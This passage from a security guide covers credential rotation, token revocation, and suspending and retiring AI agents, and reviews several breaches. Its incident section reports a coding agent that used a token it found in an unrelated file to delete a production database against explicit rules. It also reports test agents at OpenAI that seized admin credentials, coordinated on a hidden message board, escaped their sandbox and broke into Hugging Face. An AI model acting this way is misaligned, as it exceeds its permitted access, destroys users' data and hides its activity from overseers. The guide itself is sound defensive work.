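Both keys work during the overlap period, which runs from the first step to the fourth. It has to be long enough for every program to switch, but a longer overlap gives a thief more time to use the old key. For keys that sign tokens, Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend automating this kind of changeover, starting it before the old key expires, and labeling keys so other systems can identify the one in use. If a service allows only one key at a time, the shop should plan a short pause in refunds.

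The rollback plan covers the time between disabling key A and deleting it. If payments fail, the administrator switches key A back on, finds the program that still needs it, gives that program key B and returns to the third step. The shop should decide beforehand who may do this and what triggers it, such as three failed payments in five minutes. If someone has stolen key A, keeping it available for rollback also helps the thief, so the shop should use emergency revocation, even if that causes an outage.

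Jones, in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, describes what happened when engineers at the internet company Cloudflare deleted an old credential without confirming that the new one was in use. They were replacing the credential that connects the front end of R2, a file storage service, to the storage behind it:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19:49 | Engineers create a new credential and keep the old one |
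| 20:19 | They send the new one to a development copy of the service by mistake |
| 20:37 | They delete the old credential |
| 21:38 | Requests begin to fail |
| 22:30 | They send another new credential to the same wrong place |
| 22:36 | They find the mistake |
| 22:45 | The service recovers |

For 67 minutes, every write to R2 failed, as did about 35 percent of reads. The 48-minute overlap didn't help because nobody checked which credential the live service was using. The deletion also took time to spread through the storage system, so the first failures came 61 minutes later, and half an hour of monitoring would have missed them. The engineers couldn't switch the old credential back on because they had deleted it.

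Cloudflare's logs now record the last characters of the credential's identifier, and engineers must match them to the new credential before deleting the old one. According to Jones, they have also replaced hand-typed commands with a release tool that requires them to specify the environment.

A failed rotation can also lead to unauthorized escalation if an agent searches for a forgotten key to finish its task. When a credential is rejected, the agent's software should stop and alert someone rather than leave the model to solve the problem.

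### Rotations and failures for 500 agents

Suppose a company runs 500 agents around the clock, each with one credential. The failure rates below are illustrative, and a failure means an agent doesn't get a working replacement credential on the first attempt.

| Lifetime | Average exposure if nobody notices a theft | Replacements a year | Failures at 1 in 100 | Failures at 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
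| 90 days | 45 days | 2,028 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 26,071 | 261 | 2.6 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 4,380,000 | 43,800 | 438 |

If each replacement takes a person half an hour, a 90-day schedule needs about 1,000 hours of work a year, or half of one full-time job. A weekly schedule would need six or seven people, so it is practical only with automation. After a separate token theft, Cloudflare issued new secrets for all its outside services and set up a process to replace them weekly, according to its account of the incident.

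Most of the 438 failures for one-hour tokens will never interrupt an agent's work if the software renews each token after 30 minutes, because it then has another 30 minutes to try again. An outage of the authorization server is the greater danger. On that schedule, an outage of less than 30 minutes would stop no agents, but one lasting an hour would stop all 500. A company that relies on one-hour tokens therefore needs a more dependable authorization server than a company that replaces keys four times a year.

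### NIST's token guidance

NIST (2026) published its final guidance on protecting tokens on 15 September, with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance is for federal agencies and their cloud providers, and following it is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, reports these main recommendations:

- Access tokens should last no more than an hour, and services must reject expired ones.
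- Every token must specify which service it is for, and a service must reject a token that doesn't.
- Nobody should write tokens to logs.
- Organisations should replace the keys that sign tokens at least every 90 days in high-impact systems, and within a year elsewhere.

The shop's ten-minute tokens are well within the limit. The rule about logs is easier to break, because developers often log whole requests while debugging, and anyone who reads the log can use a bearer token in it until the token expires.

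Signing keys need special care because a thief who has one can keep creating new tokens, so short token lifetimes don't help. In one attack that Mascellino describes, foreign actors forged tokens with a signing key for consumer accounts. Government systems accepted the tokens, and the attackers took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The guidance therefore also says that a key should work only within the narrowest sensible boundary.

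The shop probably rents its authorization server and never handles the signing key. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, the provider is responsible for protecting signing keys and issuing tokens securely, while customers configure the service and review permissions. The shop can ask its provider how often it replaces the keys, and whether a key that signs one customer's tokens would also work for another's.

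The guidance covers signed tokens that AI agents use, but not the wider risks of agents' access. NIST and CISA are still developing guidelines for those risks.

### Choosing between scheduled rotation and short lifetimes

Short-lived tokens are the better choice wherever a service supports them. They reduce exposure far more than rotating credentials every 90 days, and renewing them automatically avoids manual mistakes like the one Cloudflare's engineers made. But the benefit depends on protecting the credential used to obtain them and on running an authorization server that rarely fails.

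Scheduled rotation is still necessary for static keys and signing keys, which can't expire every hour. It also gives the shop regular practice at replacing them. If nobody has replaced the payment key in three years, the shop may not know which programs depend on it until an emergency forces a replacement.

The refunds agent should use a short-lived certificate and ten-minute tokens bound to its private key. It should not have a refresh token for work under its own identity. The payment key should stay in the gateway, where the agent can't read it. The shop could start by replacing that key every 90 days, then switch to weekly once its script has replaced the key several times without a failed payment.

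## Reviewing, suspending and retiring agents

Automatic renewal can keep giving an agent new credentials for years after anybody needs it. In a hypothetical example from Okta, an auditor asks about an agent that read customer data on day 45, although its task ended on day 10 and the employee behind it left on day 30. The auditor wouldn't be satisfied to hear that the token was valid for 90 days. Somebody at the shop has to decide from time to time whether the refunds agent should keep its access. If it shouldn't, the shop has to end that access in every system the agent can reach.

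### Comparing granted permissions with used ones

A role review starts with the role's permissions and the calls in the gateway's log. Suppose the refunds manager and the agent's technical owner review the log for September to November. The figures are illustrative.

| Permission | Type | Uses in 91 days | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `refunds:create` | Standing | 3,367 | Keep |
| `refunds:large` | Eligible | 273 | Keep |
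| `cards:read` | Eligible | 4 | Replace with access to the last four digits |
| `orders:archive` | Eligible | 0 | Keep for product recalls |
| `stock:read` | Standing | 0 | Remove |

Somebody added `stock:read` for a trial and forgot it, so the reviewers can remove it. The agent did use `cards:read`, but only to tell two cards apart, and four digits are enough for that. The reviewers can't tell from a count of uses that a smaller permission would do, so they have to open a few of the calls. They should also check that the calls were legitimate, because an attacker's calls count as uses too.

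The review should include any permissions the agent inherits from a Microsoft blueprint. One person can safely remove a permission, but adding one should require the same two approvers as any other change to the agent's limits.

The reviewers then decide whether the agent should still exist. The refunds manager confirms that the shop needs it, that its recorded purpose matches the cases in the log, and that she is still the right sponsor. If she doesn't reply, the access should lapse. Microsoft's access packages, which bundle several permissions under one approval, work this way. According to Microsoft, the sponsor gets a notice as the end date approaches and can request an extension, which may need fresh approval. Otherwise, the agent loses the access. An ignored email could stop refunds for a morning, but staff would notice and fix that more easily than a forgotten agent that still had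 access.

### Permissions that look unused

The agent needs `orders:archive` only when a manufacturer recalls a product that the shop sold years ago. If recalls happen at random, *n* times a year on average, the chance of seeing none in a review period of *d* days is:

```text
chance of no use = e^(-n × d / 365)

once a year, 90 days reviewed:        78%
four times a year, 90 days reviewed:  37%
once a year, 365 days reviewed:       37%
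```

A review covering 90 days of activity would usually miss a permission that the agent needs once a year. Reviewing a full year catches seasonal work but still misses many irregular events.

A better test is whether the sponsor can name a specific occasion for using the permission, such as a recall, rather than just saying "we might need it." If she can, the permission can stay eligible. If she can't, the technical owner can switch it off for a few months before deleting it. During that time, the owner can send any refused calls to the sponsor, who can restore the permission within minutes if the agent needs it.

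### Events that should bring a review forward

The shop might review the agent every six months, but some changes make the last review out of date immediately.

| Event | What may have changed | What the shop should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model | The agent may use the same tools differently | Replay old cases in the test copy and compare the calls |
| New tool | It may be harmful combined with an existing permission | Review the whole role, not only the new permission |
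| Changed task | The role may no longer fit the purpose | Write a new purpose and remove what only the old task needed |
| Sponsor leaves or changes jobs | Nobody may be answering for the agent | Have a new sponsor confirm the purpose and access |
| Long inactivity | The shop may have abandoned the agent | Ask the sponsor whether to retire it |

The shop may not notice a model change if its supplier keeps the same name, so it should ask for a fixed version, or at least for notice of updates. Access can also build up gradually as the agent's tasks change. If the agent moves from refunds to warranty claims and then to deliveries, and each move only adds permissions, it ends up with access for all three jobs.

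A sponsor's departure is easy to overlook because the agent keeps working. In Entra, sponsorship passes automatically to the departing sponsor's manager, but Microsoft warns that Entra doesn't notify the manager unless administrators configure it to. They can use Microsoft's workflows to email the manager and any co-sponsors when a sponsor leaves or moves to another job. An email doesn't prove that anyone has accepted the responsibility, so the shop could give the new sponsor 14 days to confirm. If the sponsor doesn't, the shop could deactivate the agent's eligible roles, then suspend the agent after another two weeks without confirmation.

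When the refunds manager leaves, the gateway also has to stop accepting her passkey that day, and somebody else has to take over her approvals. Otherwise large refunds will either wait forever or go to the phone of a former employee who can still approve them.

Microsoft is previewing a policy for inactive agents. Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*, part of a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, says the policy notifies owners after 60 idle days, disables the agent's identity after 90, and deletes it after 455. The year between disabling and deletion leaves time to discover that someone needed the agent. But the policy would disable the identity of an agent that prepares one tax return a year, so agents like that need a time-limited exception.

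### Surveys of agents without owners

An orphaned agent is one that still has access but no sponsor responsible for it. Two surveys from January 2026 suggest that many companies would struggle to find or remove such agents.

| Respondents | Sponsor | Findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security | 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 82% had found previously unknown agents in the past year |
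| 228 IT and security professionals | Aembit | Responsibility for agents' authentication and access was fragmented |

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, conducted the larger survey online. Of its respondents, 68 percent were confident that they could see which agents they had, yet 41 percent had found unknown agents more than once in a year. Many of the confident respondents were probably wrong.

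The figures need some caution. Token Security, which sells software that finds agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The press release's headline gives 82 percent as the share of enterprises that have unknown agents, but respondents reported only that they had discovered some. An agent unknown to the security team may also have had an attentive owner in the sales department. The 21 percent figure is more relevant here, since a company without a decommissioning process depends on someone remembering each agent.

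The Alliance also ran the smaller survey, described in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). Sixty-seven percent of the organisations used agents that automate tasks. According to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*, the survey was sponsored by Aembit, which sells access software for programs and agents, and more than two-thirds of organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Without that distinction, a company can't compare the permissions an agent was granted with those it used. Neither survey counts orphaned agents directly.

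### Suspension, revocation, expiry and deletion

If the reviewer says no, or something goes wrong before the review, the shop can end access in four ways. These are easy to confuse because most control panels put them next to each other.

| Action | What it ends | Can the shop undo it? | What it may leave behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspension | The agent's ability to authenticate | Yes, by re-enabling the identity | Tokens the agent already has |
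| Revocation | One token, or one person's consent | No, the agent needs a new one | The agent's ability to get another |
| Expiry | A credential or role, at a set time | Only by renewing it | Full access until that time |
| Deletion | The identity's record | Sometimes, for a limited period | Valid tokens, and log entries that nobody can interpret |

Deletion is a poor choice in an emergency, although it looks like the strongest of these options. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a test in which a Microsoft testing tool's token still worked after the tool's account was deleted, for up to 24 hours after the token was issued. Blocking the user did eventually stop the token. This was one person's test of a token that represented a user, so a token for an agent acting as itself might behave differently. But the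 shop shouldn't assume that deleting an agent stops it, and it will want the agent's record while it investigates.

### Seven minutes after revocation

Suppose the refunds agent is working through a long list of cases on Ruth's behalf, using a refresh token it received when she consented. Its access tokens last ten minutes.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 14:00 | The agent's software uses the refresh token to get an access token that expires at 14:10 |
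| 14:02 | Ruth notices refunds going to customers who had only asked a question |
| 14:03 | An administrator revokes the refresh token, and the authorization server confirms it |
| 14:04 | The agent requests a 45-dollar refund, and the gateway pays |
| 14:09 | The agent requests another, and the gateway pays again |
| 14:10 | The access token expires |
| 14:11 | The agent's software tries to renew it, and the authorization server refuses |

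The gateway pays at 14:04 because the access token is self-contained. Its permissions and expiry time are in signed fields that the gateway can check without contacting the authorization server, and those fields did not change at 14:03. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. On some servers, revoking either kind also invalidates the other, as in Authlete's *Token revocation policy*, but a gateway that doesn't contact the server won't detect the revocation.

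At ten refunds a minute, the agent could reach the shop's daily limit of 1,000 dollars by about 14:06, so here the limit protects the shop better than the short token does. With Microsoft's usual tokens, the gap can be much longer, up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables a user's account and revokes the refresh tokens, according to ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026).

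If the agent were acting under its own identity, its software could use the certificate to get a new access token at 14:10, so the administrator would have to suspend the identity.

Under the standard, a server returns the same success code for a revoked token as for a string it doesn't recognise, so a client that sends a mistyped token may wrongly conclude that the real one was revoked. If the server returns a 503 error, the client must assume that the token still exists.

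### Asking the authorization server about a token

Token introspection closes the gap. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, Richer (2015) describes how the gateway sends the token to the authorization server, which checks whether it has expired, whether it has been revoked and whether this gateway may accept it. If the token fails, the server returns only `{"active": false}`, without a reason, so that the gateway receives no information it doesn't need.

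The receiving service has to check with the authorization server whether a token is still valid, using its own credential. It has to refuse calls when it gets no response, or an outage would let revoked tokens through. It may reuse a recent response to save time. In the example, refunds stop at 14:03 if the gateway checks every call and the server revoked the access token along with the refresh token, but the agent could still get refunds until 14:04 if the gateway reuses responses for one minute.

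For the shop, asking every time makes sense because the agent handles only a few dozen refunds a day, and an extra request for each adds very little load. For a service with millions of calls an hour, the added load can be significant. ERNW reports that Entra has no introspection endpoint because Microsoft considers a round trip for every call too much overhead.

### Shared security signals

Alternatively, the authorization server can notify services of changes as they happen. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines signed messages for this and includes "robotic users" among the subjects. The server could send `session-revoked` when the refunds agent's session has ended, `credential-change` when the shop has revoked the agent's certificate, and `token-claims-change` when the agent's role has become narrower than its token indicates.

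A message ends an agent's sessions only if the receiving service acts on it. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a July draft, requires the service to use an access token to set up a stream of messages with the sender, accept messages as they arrive or collect them regularly, and fetch the sender's signing keys. The service can also request a test message to check that the stream works. It then has to match the name in each message to its own sessions and end them. If it has the agent recorded only as "API client 17", it can't match a message about `refunds-agent` to that agent's sessions.

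A service can follow the draft while supporting only one of three kinds of message: ended sessions, changed credentials, or devices that no longer meet security rules. None of these covers changed token contents, so the shop can't assume that a compliant service will react when the shop removes a permission from the agent's role.

Microsoft's version, Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), gives an idea of how this works in practice. ERNW requested tokens for Microsoft's own services and could inspect the tokens for 740 of them, of which 33 supported CAE. It then timed four of those services, with three measurements for each kind of event:

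- SharePoint Online and Teams usually refused a revoked token within 10 to 40 seconds.
- Exchange Online often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator had explicitly revoked access.
- Microsoft Graph, the shared interface to many Microsoft services, took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event.

Three measurements are too few for precise figures, but they show that "near real time" can mean minutes. The client also chooses whether to request a CAE token, so a thief with an unprotected refresh token can request an ordinary token and avoid the signals. Microsoft allows CAE tokens to last up to 28 hours because it relies on the signals to end access, but only seven of the 33 services issued tokens that long. Administrators can shorten these tokens to the usual 60 to 90 minutes by setting a sign-in frequency.

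CAE does less for agents than for people. When software acts under its own identity, CAE covers only its requests to Microsoft Graph, and only if the software opts in, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. It responds when the identity is disabled, deleted or rated high risk. ERNW reports that outside companies can't add CAE to their own services, so the shop's payment service couldn't use it.

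Because the shop owns the gateway, it has the simpler option of keeping a list of suspended agents there and checking it on every call. This stops a suspended agent's refunds at once, whatever its token contains. The list doesn't cover the helpdesk or other services the agent reaches directly, so those still need short-lived tokens, introspection or signals.

### Stopping an agent in an emergency

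Suspending an agent in an emergency should be easier than reactivating it. In Microsoft's system, an agent's sponsor can disable it but can't re-enable it, so a worried sponsor can stop the agent immediately and an administrator decides when to turn it back on. The refunds manager, Ruth and whoever is on call should all be able to suspend the refunds agent.

They also need to know what each control turns off. In Entra, an administrator can disable one agent, or disable the blueprint principal and all its agents with it. Rencore, which sells governance software for Microsoft's services, calls the second option the tenant-wide "kill switch". A software vendor that disables its blueprint globally can also break agents in its customers' tenants, as Daily.Entra.News notes from the documentation. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes another control, a policy that blocks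 agents from getting new tokens but doesn't revoke the ones they already have.

Stopping an agent partway through a case can create problems for staff and customers. Suppose the gateway has sent the 400-dollar sofa refund, but the agent is stopped before it marks the order as refunded. The customer writes again, Ruth sees an open case, and she refunds the sofa a second time. In other cases, the agent may have promised a refund without sending it, or sent one without telling the customer.

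An orderly stop avoids this by letting the agent finish its open cases while refusing new ones. But it leaves the agent running, which is a bad idea if somebody has taken it over. If a hard stop leaves four cases half finished and Ruth needs ten minutes for each, she spends 40 minutes on them, while five more minutes of mistaken refunds could cost up to 1,000 dollars. For the refunds agent, people should use the hard stop whenever they are unsure. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could do more damage than the original fault, so its owner should work out safe stopping points in advance.

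The gateway can make a hard stop less disruptive. Its ledger lists the payments it sent but has no receipts for, and it still has its own payment key. Ordinary software can therefore do the cleanup without the suspended agent. It can check what happened to each payment with the payment service, update the orders, and give Ruth a list of customers waiting for a reply.

### Retiring the refunds agent

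Suppose the shop decides not to renew the agent at its end date, 30 June 2027. The order of the retirement steps matters, because revoking the agent's tokens first would leave open cases unfinished, and the agent could get new tokens if it could still authenticate.

1. **Stop new work.** The helpdesk stops assigning cases to the agent, and an administrator turns off whatever starts it when a message arrives.
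2. **Settle running tasks.** The agent finishes its open cases or hands them to Ruth. The refunds manager cancels pending requests for large refunds, and the gateway checks every payment without a receipt.
3. **Suspend the identity.** The authorization server stops accepting the agent, and SPIRE stops issuing certificates to it. The last certificate stays valid until its own expiry date, so blocking only SPIRE isn't enough.
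4. **Revoke grants and tokens.** An administrator cancels Ruth's consent, any refresh tokens and any reusable approvals, such as the one for 30 faulty lamps. Access tokens that nobody can revoke run out within ten minutes.
5. **Remove roles and external accounts.** The agent loses refunds-basic and its eligible roles, then its accounts in the order system, the helpdesk and the mail system.
6. **Deal with sub-agents and scheduled jobs.** The photo sub-agent has its own identity and needs the same treatment, unless another agent uses it. A nightly job that reopens old cases could keep failing for months, or start working again if someone reuses the account.
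7. **Keep the logs.** The shop stores them with the provisioning record, so that an accountant in 2029 can find out what "refunds-agent" was and who answered for it.
8. **Test every old credential.** Someone tries each of them against the live services and confirms that it fails.

Companies can easily leave the fifth step half done. Rencore checks for "half-decommissioned" agents in Entra, whose user account is disabled while the agent identity is still enabled. Such an agent looks retired because its mailbox has gone, but it can still get tokens and use its permissions. The payment key, by contrast, belongs to the gateway, so the shop should cancel it only if no other agent or program makes payments through the gateway.

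The shop should also never give the old name to a new agent. If someone forgot to remove `refunds-agent` from one service's list of permitted callers, a new agent with that name would inherit the access.

The shop needs an access token and the certificate for the final test, so just before the third step, the technical owner gets one last token and keeps both in a protected place.

| Old credential | Test | Expected result |
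| --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate | Request an access token | The authorization server refuses |
| Last access token | Look up a dummy order | The gateway returns 401 |
| Refresh token from Ruth's consent | Request a new access token | The authorization server refuses |
| Helpdesk account | Sign in | The helpdesk refuses |
| Reference number of an old approval | Retry a refund on a dummy order, using a test agent | The gateway refuses and pays nothing |

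Before each test, the tester should also confirm that the same request succeeds with another agent's valid token, because looking up a missing dummy order fails with any token. She should run the tests right after retirement and again once the longest-lived credential has expired. If a credential still works in the first run but fails in the second, revocation didn't reach that service, and the shop should fix this before it has to stop another agent urgently.

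## How long-lived agent privileges have failed

In 2025, the security company SpyCloud learned that a thief had probably read its customer records through Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. SpyCloud was no longer a Drift customer, but according to its *Salesloft Drift Incident*, a token still connected the chatbot to its records, and the company cancelled that token only after hearing about the theft.

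In 2026, a thief also broke into Vercel, a web hosting company where an employee had connected an AI office tool to a work account. Other failures involved no thief. At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, a coding agent deleted the live database by mistake. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to.

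The controls that help depend on the cause of the failure. Someone who steals a credential often uses it from an unfamiliar place, which a service can detect, but an agent that makes a mistake usually sends requests from the machine where it is supposed to run, so checking where requests come from usually won't catch the mistake.

### The tokens stolen from Drift

Salesloft, which sells the Drift chatbot, kept OAuth tokens for the services its customers had connected to Drift. Many had connected Salesforce, where companies store customer records. An intruder got into Salesloft's code storage in March 2025 and later reached the cloud systems that held the tokens, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*.

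Google threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thief used the tokens to search customers' accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token that Drift had for Salesforce. The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 possibly affected organisations.

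Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, which doesn't obviously require access to every support case (Cloudflare, 2025). The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce records on the evening of 12 August, explored them for several days, and copied the text of the support cases on 17 August. Drift's access was revoked on 20 August, the same day Salesloft published a notice asking customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. The notice didn't say that tokens had already been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025), so customers could have followed it without checking whether their data had been taken. Cloudflare didn't hear about the problem until 23 August.

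The stolen text contained more credentials, because customers sometimes paste keys into messages when they ask for help. Anyone with permission to read support cases could therefore collect those keys too. Cloudflare searched the text and found 104 API tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them. Larsen and colleagues believe the thief was mainly after credentials like these.

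Some access also continued after 20 August. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, and it invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens by replacing its own central keys. It couldn't invalidate API keys this way, so customers who had used them to connect services had to revoke each key at the service that accepted it.

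Other companies that had used Drift fared better. Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) says that its Secureworks business had removed Drift and all of Drift's connections in April, four months before the theft. Sophos itself still used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* says that the thief tried to reach Okta's records with a stolen token but failed because Okta accepted requests only from approved internet addresses.

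| Customer | Drift's access in August 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare | Connected to Salesforce | The thief copied the text of support cases |
| SpyCloud | Still connected, although SpyCloud was a former customer | The thief probably read customer records |
| Secureworks | None | No effect |
| Sophos | No direct connection to Salesforce | Salesforce unaffected, but another company's system exposed limited support data about 20 customers |
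| Okta | Connected, but only from approved addresses | The thief's attempts failed |

Okta has an interest in promoting its own defences, but its argument is sound. Salesloft published the IP addresses that Drift's legitimate traffic came from and told customers to treat traffic from any other address as suspect. A service that accepted Drift's tokens only from those addresses would have refused a stolen token used from elsewhere, however long the token lasted. The restriction would not stop a thief who sent requests from Drift's own servers.

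Later that year, attackers did much the same thing to Gainsight, another business application. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that from late October the attackers used valid Gainsight tokens to reach the Salesforce records of an undisclosed number of companies. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and again avoided a breach.

### An AI tool that Vercel hadn't bought

The companies in the Drift theft had chosen Drift at some point, but Vercel wasn't a customer of Context.ai, which made the AI Office Suite. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* reports that a Vercel employee had signed up for the suite with a work account and clicked something equivalent to "Allow All".

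In March 2026, an intruder got into Context.ai's cloud systems. The company hired a forensic firm, warned the one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the systems behind its consumer product. In April, after hearing from Vercel, it concluded that the intruder had probably also taken some consumers' OAuth tokens. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says the intruder appears to have used one of those tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

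From there, according to Vercel, the attacker took over the employee's Google account and then the employee's Vercel account. The attacker used that access to enter a Vercel environment and decrypt environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they run. Vercel describes the variables the attacker reached as non-sensitive.

No one at either company was well placed to cancel the token. Vercel had no contract with Context.ai that would have put the tool on a list of suppliers to review. Context.ai had no reason to consider Vercel a customer to warn. The employee knew about the connection but may not have known about the break-in. Forrester calls this a "definition gap", because a company that reviews its vendors won't review a tool it doesn't count as a vendor.

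Vercel would have been more likely to find the connection if it had listed every outside program with access to its Google accounts. It could also have required an administrator to approve any new program that asked for broad access. Context.ai closed the product's systems, but shutting down a server doesn't cancel a token that somebody has already copied from it. A company that discontinues a product also needs to revoke its users' tokens, just as the shop does when it retires an agent.

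### A token for managing web addresses

On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding program Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS in staging, a test copy of the company's software. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane), the company's founder describes how the agent deleted the live database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the cloud company that hosted them.

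A summary on bubbles.town gives the sequence:

1. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match, and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.
2. It looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
3. Someone had created that token to add and remove custom web addresses. But Railway accepted it for any operation, including deleting live storage.
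4. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The whole thing took nine seconds, and the backups disappeared too because they were on the same volume.

PocketOS noticed the deletion because its customers' records were gone. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that the company had to fall back on a three-month-old backup, and that rental companies lost reservations and customer sign-ups they needed for the weekend. Railway later restored the data from off-site backups. It also added a delay to deletions, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Cancelling the token afterwards couldn't have undone the damage, because a single call had caused it.

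The PocketOS agent apparently treated a token it could read as one it was allowed to use. This was the agent's own mistake, but it was also unauthorized escalation, as in the invented coat refund.

Crane published an explanation in which the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. A model's later explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but the incident does show that PocketOS's instruction not to take such actions didn't stop the agent.

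Crane puts much of the blame on Cursor and Railway. Railway's design looks like the biggest problem, since a token limited to web addresses would have made the deletion fail with an error. But the token was also in a file the agent could read, and PocketOS could have kept it somewhere else.

### One credential for many agents at OpenAI

The PocketOS agent made one bad decision in a few seconds, while OpenAI's agents misused credentials over about two months before anyone connected them with the break-in at Hugging Face.

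OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and ran them in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents did need software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package store called Artifactory. Many of them used the same credential for it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this timeline:

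| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving notes for one another in the package store |
| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator credentials for the store |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to the test, but let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find an unauthorized account, take the store offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
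| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |

The agents moved between systems by combining credentials with software flaws. They eventually ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used publicly exposed credentials to enter accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

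OpenAI describes the break-in as an unintended result of the agents' attempts to solve their test tasks. Outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents coordinating a hack over several days on an unapproved message board.

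The shared credential made the message board possible because it let the agents put files in the store, so they could write notes without exploiting a flaw. With its own credential that could only download packages, each agent would have needed another way to leave messages. Separate credentials would also have made it easier to see which agents were writing notes.

OpenAI stopped giving new research workloads the shared credential on 5 and 6 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents still got out through a different flaw and built another message board. So the credential partly explains how the agents came to work together, but replacing it sooner might not have prevented the break-in.

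The Hugging Face credentials belonged to people, who had presumably exposed them by accident, and the credentials still worked when the agents found them. One agent used an exposed token on 13 May, and other agents found six more on 26 May.

The incident also shows that a credential's breadth affects how much an agent can reach. One agent got a temporary credential for a single Hugging Face server. It could read information about that server, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Another agent took a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's server clusters. It could then list about 54 destinations and see a whole cluster's inventory with the equivalent of read-only administrator access.

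Cancelling the credentials that OpenAI had issued was not enough to end the agents' access. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material for a signing key that earlier agents had left in the store, and used it to create a new administrator token.

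### How common permanent and unused access is

Companies mostly publish accounts like these after something has gone badly wrong, so they don't show how many tokens are waiting to cause the next incident. BlueFlag Security's *The State of Developer Risk 2026* gives some idea for code repositories. Pogorelec (2026), in *99% of repository access tokens never expire*, reports these shares of the tokens that BlueFlag measured:

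| Property | Share of tokens |
| --- | --- |
| No expiry date | 99% |
| Can change code | 84% |
| Unused for more than 90 days but still valid | 47% |

Some tokens must have all three properties. Even with as little overlap as possible, the share is:

```text
99 + 84 + 47 - 200 = 30 percent
```

So at least three tokens in ten could change a company's code, had no expiry date, and had gone unused for three months.

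People also had more access than they used. The average developer had not used 61 percent of the permissions they held. In four out of five organisations, at least one developer account still had administrator permissions after more than 90 days of inactivity.

Sixty-eight percent of the developer and service accounts that agents operated under had administrator permissions. In six out of ten organisations with AI activity, agents used tokens that could copy every repository.

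BlueFlag sells access controls, so it benefits if these numbers alarm people. It pooled data from the organisations it measured, which may not be typical, and one large company with thousands of tokens can count for more than many small ones. The expiry figure is the hardest to dispute, because a token either has an expiry date or doesn't. Some of the tokens counted as unused may be for jobs that run only once a year.

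BlueFlag also reports that non-human identities outnumber developers eight to one, but it counts each access token as an identity, so one developer with eight tokens would produce that ratio. The ratio is a reasonable measure of how many credentials a company has to manage, but not of how many agents or programs it runs.

### Where shorter lifetimes and step-up checks would not have helped

Short lifetimes would have helped most with credentials that people had left behind. If the keys in Cloudflare's support cases had lasted an hour, most would have been useless long before anyone stole the text. The same is true of the Hugging Face credentials in the public dataset. SpyCloud's old connection would also have been useless if its refresh token had expired when the contract did.

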